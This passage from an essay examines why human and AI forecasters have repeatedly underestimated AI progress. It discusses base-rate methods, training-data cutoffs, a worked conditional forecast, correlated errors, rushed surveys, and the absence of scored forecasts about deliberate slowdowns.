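One likely reason is that AI forecasters use the same methods as people. ForecastBench takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, where the past is usually a good guide. A system can do very well on these questions by finding a sensible base rate and adjusting it slightly, but this method fails when growth compounds. A model's training data also ends months before anyone uses the model, so the model will underestimate what AI can already do unless it searches for recent news and gives that news enough weight.

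In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, for example, Alexander (2026) used FutureSearch's system to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. According to its explanation, halving infections "without transformative AI acceleration" would be extremely difficult, given 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine for colds and a list of steps that would all have to succeed.

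The explanation gave no probability for such an acceleration. The 7% may therefore be closer to a conditional forecast for a world where AI doesn't transform medicine. If AI had a 20% chance of doing so, and that raised the chance of success to 40%, the overall forecast would be:

(0.80 × 7%) + (0.20 × 40%) = 14%

A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement isn't reassuring if they all left out the same factor.

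Some experts told Alexander that AI progress poses no special problem for forecasters. One wrong forecast about a Millennium Prize Problem does prove little, but Alexander replies that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

### How much the misses prove

Many of the misses share a cause, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. If six independent forecasts were each equally likely to be too high or too low, all six would be too low only one time in 64. But if every forecaster chose a figure between the old trend and the new one, all six would be too low whenever the new trend continued. If the new trend had a 50% chance of continuing, six low forecasts would be no more surprising than one. Forecasters who now raise all their estimates to correct for past errors could be too high on all of them if progress slows.

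The record also consists largely of benchmark scores, which are easy to check. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write for a subject as vague as AI progress. Asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index can help, but it takes more work and still misses some ideas. As a result, forecasters know much more about how well they predict test scores than about how well they predict AI's usefulness in a hospital or a bank.

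Haste may have caused some errors too. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first LEAP surveys, according to Murphy and colleagues, and Todd describes his own forecasts as rushed. More careful forecasts might have been more accurate, but nobody has compared rushed and careful forecasts on the same questions about AI.

The largest gap in the record is that it has no scored forecasts of deliberate slowdowns. The closest is a question from the AI Digest survey about the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. That share was about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecaster expected it to be 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 0.6%. Some forecasters had predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and fears about safety to alarm the public.

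Together with Cybench, this suggests that forecasters in 2025 expected society to react to AI sooner than it did. But neither question was about a law, a treaty or a pause in training. The US government's suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 also showed how quickly the situation could change. Most forecasts about such events have deadlines in 2027 or later, so forecasters don't yet know whether they tend to expect too much restraint or too little.
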